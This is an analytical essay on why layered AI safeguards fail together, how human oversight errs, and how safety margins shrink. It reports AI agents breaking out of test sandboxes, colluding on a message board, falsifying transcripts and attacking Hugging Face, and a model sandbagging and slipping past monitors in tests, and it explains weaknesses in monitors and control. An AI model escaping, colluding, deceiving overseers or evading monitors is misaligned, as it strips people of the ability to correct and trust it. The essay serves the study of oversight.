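Some combinations of safeguards fail much more independently than others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. One check was a fixed set of 174 rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4 per cent and one AI judge missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 1.3 per cent, almost exactly the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two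 AI judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would have missed 1.1 per cent together if they had failed independently, but they missed 5.2 per cent, so when one failed, the other also failed about half the time.

Yang also found that making a layer more accurate does not necessarily add any protection. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the AI judges would already have stopped every additional action those rules caught.

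The good result for rules probably overstates how well they work, because their developers had adjusted them using most of the test cases. On an outside set of cases, the rules missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions, and their failures overlapped more with the judges'. Also, nobody in Yang's tests was trying to beat the checks. An attacker, or an AI agent determined to finish its task, would look for actions that every layer misses, and average rates on ordinary cases are a poor guide to how often either would find one.

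### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

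They chose seven real techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's ratings to train the model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies the ratings by applying written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

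Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

1. The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
2. AI capability becomes extreme or rises in sudden jumps.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
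6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Models carry over what they learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai judged the technique prone to the problem, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad carry-over |
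|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

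They filled in the 49 cells by reasoning about how each technique works, with support from published research, and ran no experiments. For example, RLHF gets a "yes" for capability because people cannot accurately rate work far beyond their own skills. It gets a "no" for collusion because the ratings come from people, so there is no second AI system to collude with.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. All three are cheap and easy to add to current models, but a developer who uses them together has far less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, poor generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although they know of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate. Poor generalization affects six of the seven techniques and resembles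 the fault in Anthropic's early Claude 4 models, whose safety training for chat did not extend to their work as agents.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their text is sometimes inconsistent with their table. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four. They also list capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark there in the table. In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception, although the table and an earlier passage also include bad carry-over.

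A "yes" can also mean anything from a small chance of failure to near certainty, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from these answers. Dung and Mai also deliberately left out monitoring, testing and governance, which make up many of the safeguards around a finished model. Their table is a good reason to doubt that one of today's training methods will work when another fails, but it is weak evidence about whether oversight as a whole will fail.

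### One contractor, four companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Irregular, which has roughly 45 staff (The Indian Express, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*), says the break-ins came from one issue, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to a single test scenario. If so, the disclosures are weaker evidence of a problem with the models than four separate losses of control would be.

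In an estimate of how often safeguards fail, these four disclosures count as closer to one observation than to four. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* stresses that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a different failure, because agents there escaped from OpenAI's own sandbox.

The contractor's mistake also weakened two safeguards at once, because the sandbox and the model's restraint both depended on the false assumption that the machines were offline.

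We don't know how far the problem spread. In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The Record noted that the firm's later report still gave no total and used words such as "several" and "a handful".

One advantage of a shared supplier is that a single repair can protect every client. Irregular says it fixed the fault before the first disclosure on 30 July. SC Media recommends recording every test's configuration, so that a contractor who discovers an error months later can tell clients which runs it affected. A company could also block outside traffic on a network it controls, and the block would hold even if the contractor's isolation failed. Hiring a second contractor would help less if both firms built their tests from the same template.

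### Copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and whatever causes one copy to misbehave is likely to affect others in the same position. For example, most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Using one copy to watch another therefore adds less protection than using a checker with different weaknesses.

Buying the second model from another company helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62 per cent had security flaws and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a mixture of models will provide less protection than it does now.

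Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence. Testers give a checker two sets of flaws, one produced by the model it checks and one from an unrelated source, and compare the share it misses in each. If it misses 30 per cent of the model's flaws and 10 per cent of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker is a poor choice for that model. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Fixed rules and mathematical proofs can remove the dependence for the kinds of flaw they cover, which fits Yang's finding about rules and AI judges. Developers can cut the connections between copies to stop them from misleading one another, and start with small batches so that people see a fault before thousands of copies repeat it.

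### AI systems that watch AI systems

AI systems increasingly help write and run the monitors meant to watch them. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and judged which suspicious cases were cheating. If the model doesn't recognise a trick as cheating, it may use the trick in its research and then miss it when reviewing. Ghanem also cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that AI judges recognise and favour their own output.

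Ghanem claims more broadly that AI systems from one family will fail together when they write, defend and test software. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis because researchers have measured such overlap in failures between pairs of programs, and between models judging models, but not across all three jobs.

Monitors may also rely on the same source of information, such as the transcripts that some of OpenAI's agents falsified in July. An automated monitor, a human reviewer and a later investigator might all read the same transcript, and a convincing forgery would mislead all three. Developers can reduce this risk by recording an agent's commands on a separate system that the agent cannot write to.

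A sufficiently deceptive model might weaken a monitor on purpose. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that if an AI system can take part in its own safety assessment, the assessors must address how far they can trust the material it helped produce. A monitor would deserve more trust if it came from an unrelated model family and were tested on faults that the monitored system did not supply.

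People can also add some independence, especially by deciding what the monitor should look for. An error in that specification will affect every check based on it in the same way. But Ghanem warns that a person who sees the monitor's output before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check, so reviewers should sometimes judge a case before seeing that output.

### What single failures leave open

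If three layers each fail 1 per cent of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from zero to 1 per cent of the time. The rate is zero if their failures never all coincide and 1 per cent if they always do. More reports of single failures would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not show where in that range the joint rate falls. We therefore can't tell whether the whole system will fail just from knowing that every layer has failed before or that there are many layers.

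July's attack gives some support to both views. The layers that failed or were switched off all belonged to OpenAI. The layer that eventually worked was the security of a separate organisation, Hugging Face.

Anyone who claims that layered safeguards are enough bears the burden of proof. Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. The target was a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. One step claimed that several controls were jointly sufficient. The team recorded a serious objection that they had not resolved, that this claim requires the controls to share no failure mode. They also noted that two claims about the agent's abilities rested on the same kind of test. Their plan included physical limits on the robots, meant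 to prevent harm even if dangerous code got through every software check.

AI companies could provide better evidence by reporting which safeguards were active in each incident, which failed and which worked. Engineers could then start to estimate a beta factor for AI safeguards from data.

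## Human error in building and running oversight

All these safeguards depend on people to write tests, read alerts, or decide whether an odd result is worth a delay. The third premise of the argument from past failures is that these people will keep making mistakes. Hardly anyone doubts this, but it is less clear how often those mistakes will defeat oversight.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

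Governments often promise that a person will check an algorithm's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to accept bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The policies can also do harm, because an agency that has appointed a reviewer finds it easier to justify a faulty algorithm. Green wants agencies to show that their form of review works before they rely on it.

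Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this deference in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. No hospital would tolerate a system that was wrong so often, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many errors would get through in practice. But the radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

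Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for reviewers to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did little to make the answers more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but companies rarely give reviewers unlimited time.

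The number of alarms is a problem too. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 174 hours a day, so the company needs 22 full-time reviewers or has to spend less time on each alarm. Because more than 95 per cent of the alarms are false, reviewers may also stop looking closely, a problem safety engineers call alert fatigue.

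### Mistakes in the design

Some safeguards are faulty before any reviewer sees them. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) attributes this partly to the developers' choice of training data. The data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

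At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators thought it had closed. The designers had measured the command instead of the valve's position, which operators needed to know. Monitors that read only a transcript the AI agent can edit have a similar flaw, because the transcript may not match what the agent did.

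Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how MCAS began as a minor feature for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and staff judged each change acceptable at the time. Faulty sensor data triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The danger came from the combination of changes, so careful work on each one did not prevent the crashes.

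The 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's tests also began with a design mistake, the belief that the test machines were offline. These examples are good evidence that competent people will build faulty safeguards, including some that look fine in testing. They also suggest that testing safeguards under the conditions they will really face would help.

### Whether anyone will watch AI as closely as an employee

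A company might reply that it already knows how to supervise fallible and occasionally dishonest workers. Google DeepMind relied on that comparison in a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. To cause such harm under similar supervision, a model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in tests of both abilities.

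Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that DeepMind had offered an intuitive analogy with employees but no real evidence for it.

The reviewers first doubted that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm even when only humans are involved. They defined severe harm as a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth,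 because a single change that had passed the normal checks was enough. Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' definition, but one case is enough to disprove a claim that such harm cannot happen.

They also doubted that companies would supervise AI as strictly as they supervise staff. Close supervision costs money, and the number of reviewers is unlikely to grow as fast as AI's output. People also tend to trust a system more the longer they use it, and may give it broader permissions to save time. Unlike an employee, a model can work very fast and in many places at once, every copy has the same weaknesses, and it may have programming or hacking skills that its reviewers can't follow. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts without resolving them. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

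Much of the problem was that DeepMind's paper referred to "default" oversight without saying who would review the model's work, how quickly anyone could step in, or who could shut the model down. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in a real decision or meant it only as research. They did not try to prove that harm would follow. In some ways, a company can also watch a model more closely than it can watch a person, since it can record every command and test copies in thousands of staged situations. The review is therefore best read as a strong objection to assuming good supervision, but it leaves open whether a company that specified and tested its supervision could do better.

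### How warning signs become normal

The people who made the mistakes described so far did not see the danger. An organisation can also see a warning, discuss it openly and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

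Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, engineers had found that gas was eroding the rings, which the design did not allow for. They investigated and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle's next safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, and they came to expect erosion. On one flight, the erosion was a third as deep as the damage that had made a ring fail in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

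The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. The launch had already been delayed several times, and by then engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, as they once had. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were experienced, followed the procedures and believed it was safe.

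Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisations:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People treat the absence of a disaster so far as proof of safety.
- Information about a danger stays in one part of the organisation and never reaches the people who could act on it.
- Outside regulators gradually become partners of the companies they regulate.

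Barkett and colleagues use Boeing as an example. Its own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator, whose managers overruled the regulator's engineers when they raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues note that AI companies regulate themselves even more than Boeing did, because they write, run and enforce most of their own safety rules. They also point out that the leading AI companies are young, whereas NASA and Boeing had decades of experience and their safety standards still slipped.

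This only partly fits what happened at OpenAI. Staff saw early signs of the agents' message board and let the tests go on, which resembles the O-ring case. But the people leading the response in July still didn't know that the board existed, so they had not learned to accept it. The third mechanism, in which information doesn't reach the people who need it, explains that part better. The remedies also differ, because a company that has learned to accept bad signs needs somebody with the authority to say no, while one whose staff don't share what they know needs better reporting.

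Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. They concede that their three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, cannot show how often drift ends in failure. All three are famous because they ended badly, and official inquiries seldom examine organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. So the paper gives good reason to expect drift at AI companies but much weaker reason to expect a catastrophe from it.

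### What departing staff said

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current framework for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argues that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely.

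He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports his view that this approach builds in periodic failures, which could have worse consequences as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup that inevitable human errors don't lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

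OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply. But the reply mostly describes what OpenAI does after it notices trouble, which doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the method relies on noticing trouble after it starts.

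Some people still at OpenAI partly agreed with him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam, who called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company learned that by releasing systems step by step. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which teaches companies little.

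*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, stayed but said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Days after Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees.

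People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, so we can't infer from a run of resignations what most employees think. Achiam and Hubinger are in some ways better witnesses, because they conceded important points while still working for the companies. But the two sets of complaints differ in kind. Robinson's first demand, for expertise from other industries, is about human error, and a company could start meeting it by hiring people. His second is for new science, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make a more capable model behave safely when people aren't watching. A good safety culture can't supply that knowledge, though it can help a company admit that it lacks it. Mowshowitz similarly argues that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence.

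### How dangerous industries became safer

The industries that Robinson wants to copy have impressive safety records. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell nearly 40-fold, from about one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Pilots still make mistakes, but airlines, manufacturers and regulators investigated accidents and changed aircraft, training and procedures so that the same mistake was less likely to kill anyone again.

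They also learned to study near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. American authorities then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people report mistakes in confidence and generally without punishment. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one publicly, which is a strong reason to share such reports routinely.

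Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, doubted that learning would be enough everywhere. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he described two features that make a system dangerous. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both features because they will happen sooner or later, however good the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

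Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations run complex and hazardous operations with remarkably few disasters. Rosenbacke and colleagues list habits they share, such as paying attention to weak signals and near misses, protecting people who disagree, and being ready to interrupt routine work when a risk appears. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow. Still, none of them led to an accidental nuclear war, so supporters of the high-reliability theory can also cite part of this history.

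OpenAI's test systems were complex in Perrow's sense, because a shared internal service became a meeting place for agents without anyone intending it. But the systems were not tightly coupled, at least at first. Staff had weeks between the first signs and the attack on Hugging Face to stop the run, so the habits of a high-reliability organisation would probably have helped. Perrow's theory would apply more strongly to systems that could do serious damage within minutes.

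AI companies would find those habits harder to copy because their products change quickly. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same dangerous routine thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while an AI company replaces its main product every few months. Some of what its staff have learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

### Keeping people in charge with ordinary controls

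Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about oversight, though they don't trust the individual reviewer. They expect that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, the person will approve actions without properly checking them or the company will lose out to a less careful competitor. They think most of the useful methods lie between this extreme and leaving every decision to the machine.

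Many of these methods come from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it once it crosses a preset limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a person who notices a mistake late can still undo it. None of these methods depends on somebody paying perfect attention, so they help address the problem found in the experiments on reviewers.

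Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to deal with companies that neglect safety. Firms running American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early airlines all went through periods of competing by skimping on safety. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger, and the firms did not bear the full consequences. Regulation changed this by imposing standards, inspections and liability. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of the companies they compare and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

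The comparison covers only a few companies, and caution was surely not Waymo's only advantage. A more serious problem with using the essay as a guide to 2026 is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume the risks of AI come mainly from using it and much less from developing it. Yet the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during testing, before licences and liability for finished products could help. The technical half of the essay's case holds up better, since least privilege and a tested network block are safeguards those companies lacked.

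They also base part of their confidence on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. DeepMind's test, in which models swayed people's decisions, does not refute this, because time pressure and weak supervision may have contributed to the result. But a reviewer can make a harmful decision without acting against their own interests, so the prediction justifies less confidence than it seems to.

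### From mistake to disaster

Human fallibility is excellent evidence that errors will occur, but to predict disasters we also need to know how many errors people catch in time and how many of the rest they can reverse. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 serious mistakes a year. Colleagues and monitors catch 99 per cent of them before they do harm, and people can repair nine of the remaining ten. That leaves one irreversible mistake a year. If the staff made half as many mistakes, there would be one every two years. If the company instead caught 99.9 per cent of the original 1,000, there would be one every ten years.

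The figures are invented, but they show how aviation could become much safer even though pilots kept making mistakes. They also show how oversight could get worse without anyone becoming more careless. If the share of mistakes caught in time fell from 99 to 90 per cent, perhaps because the systems had become faster, the same staff would cause ten irreversible mistakes a year instead of one. These estimates are too low when a mistake also disables the means of catching it, as when an engineer misconfigures a monitor.

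Catching a mistake and recovering from it are separate abilities. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after only 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. By contrast, Boeing and its regulator had a clear warning after the first 737 MAX crash and a little over four months to act on it, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second crash.

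Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires that somebody can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference, and must answer for failing to do so. They want AI companies to state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. For the last, they suggest publishing how long each new system took to build and how long its independent review took. If reviews keep falling behind, the company is starting new work before it understands the systems it has already built.

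Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with a collection of fifty older checks on power and error. For example, any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production without fear of punishment, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far. They report that almost every check in the collection began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others, which is encouraging for a company willing to go first. But we can't use the collection to estimate how likely a new check is to last, because it consists of checks that became established and will leave out most of those that people tried and abandoned. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that the theories behind their measures don't prove that the measures will work.

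Rosenbacke and colleagues use Credit Suisse to warn against judging oversight by its formal powers. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and taken many lesser steps, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore ask companies to report whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a system, and how many decisions changed after somebody objected. A high number of stops could result from either alert supervision or careless earlier work. The number of changed decisions is more useful because it shows whether people who notice a problem can do anything about it.

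## Shrinking safety margins

The fourth premise of the argument from past failures is that the room for mistakes, which engineers call a safety margin, is shrinking. This margin is the reserve between normal operation and irreversible harm. In AI oversight, it can consist of strength, time or the ability to recover.

A safeguard has a strength margin if it can withstand more than the AI system can bring against it. The time margin is how long overseers have to notice a problem and act before it does serious damage. Recoverability is how much of the damage people can undo afterwards. For example, a dam keeps the town below it safe if it can hold more water than the river ever carries. If the dam breaks, a day's warning would still let the residents get out, and they might be able to rebuild.

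### How a margin disappears

Suppose a safeguard is eight times as strong as it needs to be. The AI system's capability doubles every 4 months, and engineers double the safeguard's strength every 8. After *t* months the margin is

8 × 2<sup>*t*/8</sup> ÷ 2<sup>*t*/4</sup> = 8 × 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>

The eightfold safety margin halves every 8 months, so it is gone after 24 months. In that time, the engineers made the safeguard eight times stronger, but the system became 64 times more capable. Starting with a sixteenfold margin would have added only 8 months. If the engineers had doubled the safeguard's strength every 4 months, the margin would not have shrunk.

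Safeguard failures can become harder to recover from without becoming more frequent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious control failure each year, and people recover from 99 per cent of such failures. The chance of an unrecovered failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000 a year. If the chance of recovery falls to 50 per cent, the yearly risk rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40, which is fifty times as high. Over ten years, the risk of at least one unrecovered failure rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

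A constant failure rate can therefore become unacceptable, and counting failures alone would not reveal the increased risk. To restore the original risk, engineers would have to cut the yearly chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

All these figures are invented. Nobody has a scale that measures both the strength of a sandbox and the hacking ability of the agent inside it, and nobody has measured the chance of recovery. The evidence is about whether each margin is growing, shrinking or staying the same.

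### Strength: what the systems can do

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, measures a model's capability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

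Hacking ability matters more directly for containment. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow. It has also found that the measured rate of progress depends on how much computing power testers let an agent use, so these doubling times are rough.

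OpenAI's own risk ratings rose quickly over the same period. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was "Critical". Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

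The move from High to Critical took about seven months, but this doesn't reliably measure how fast the capability grew, because OpenAI gave the High rating in February as a precaution and the model may not quite have deserved it. The evidence for the Critical rating in September is more direct. In tests run by outside experts or by OpenAI, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox. AI companies rely on sandboxes too, so the ability that makes Astra useful to security engineers also reduces the safety margin of the environments where its successors will train.

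OpenAI tested its safeguards in September by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and said, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that no agent had found an easy route to the internet that also hid its activity from the monitors. So the sandboxes alone had little or no margin left, and OpenAI was depending on its monitors as well. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed those defences earlier in the year and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed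 every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Safeguards can also improve faster than in the invented example. In 2025, the UK government publicised a roughly 40-fold increase, over about six months, in the effort needed to get past one leading company's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, in which case defences could improve as models become more capable. The capability trends alone therefore don't show that the strength margin is shrinking everywhere, but September's results suggest that it is already thin for sandboxes that hold the most capable agents.

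### Time: reasoning that is harder to read

A monitor that can read a model's written plan can respond before the model acts on it, whereas a monitor that sees only actions may have to wait until the harm has begun. In July 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories called this advantage a "new and fragile opportunity" in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025).

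GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, is evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile. OpenAI's safety report on the model, quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there, scoring 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, according to Forkast. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test deliberately, it could do so without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

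Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking reasoning. It also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

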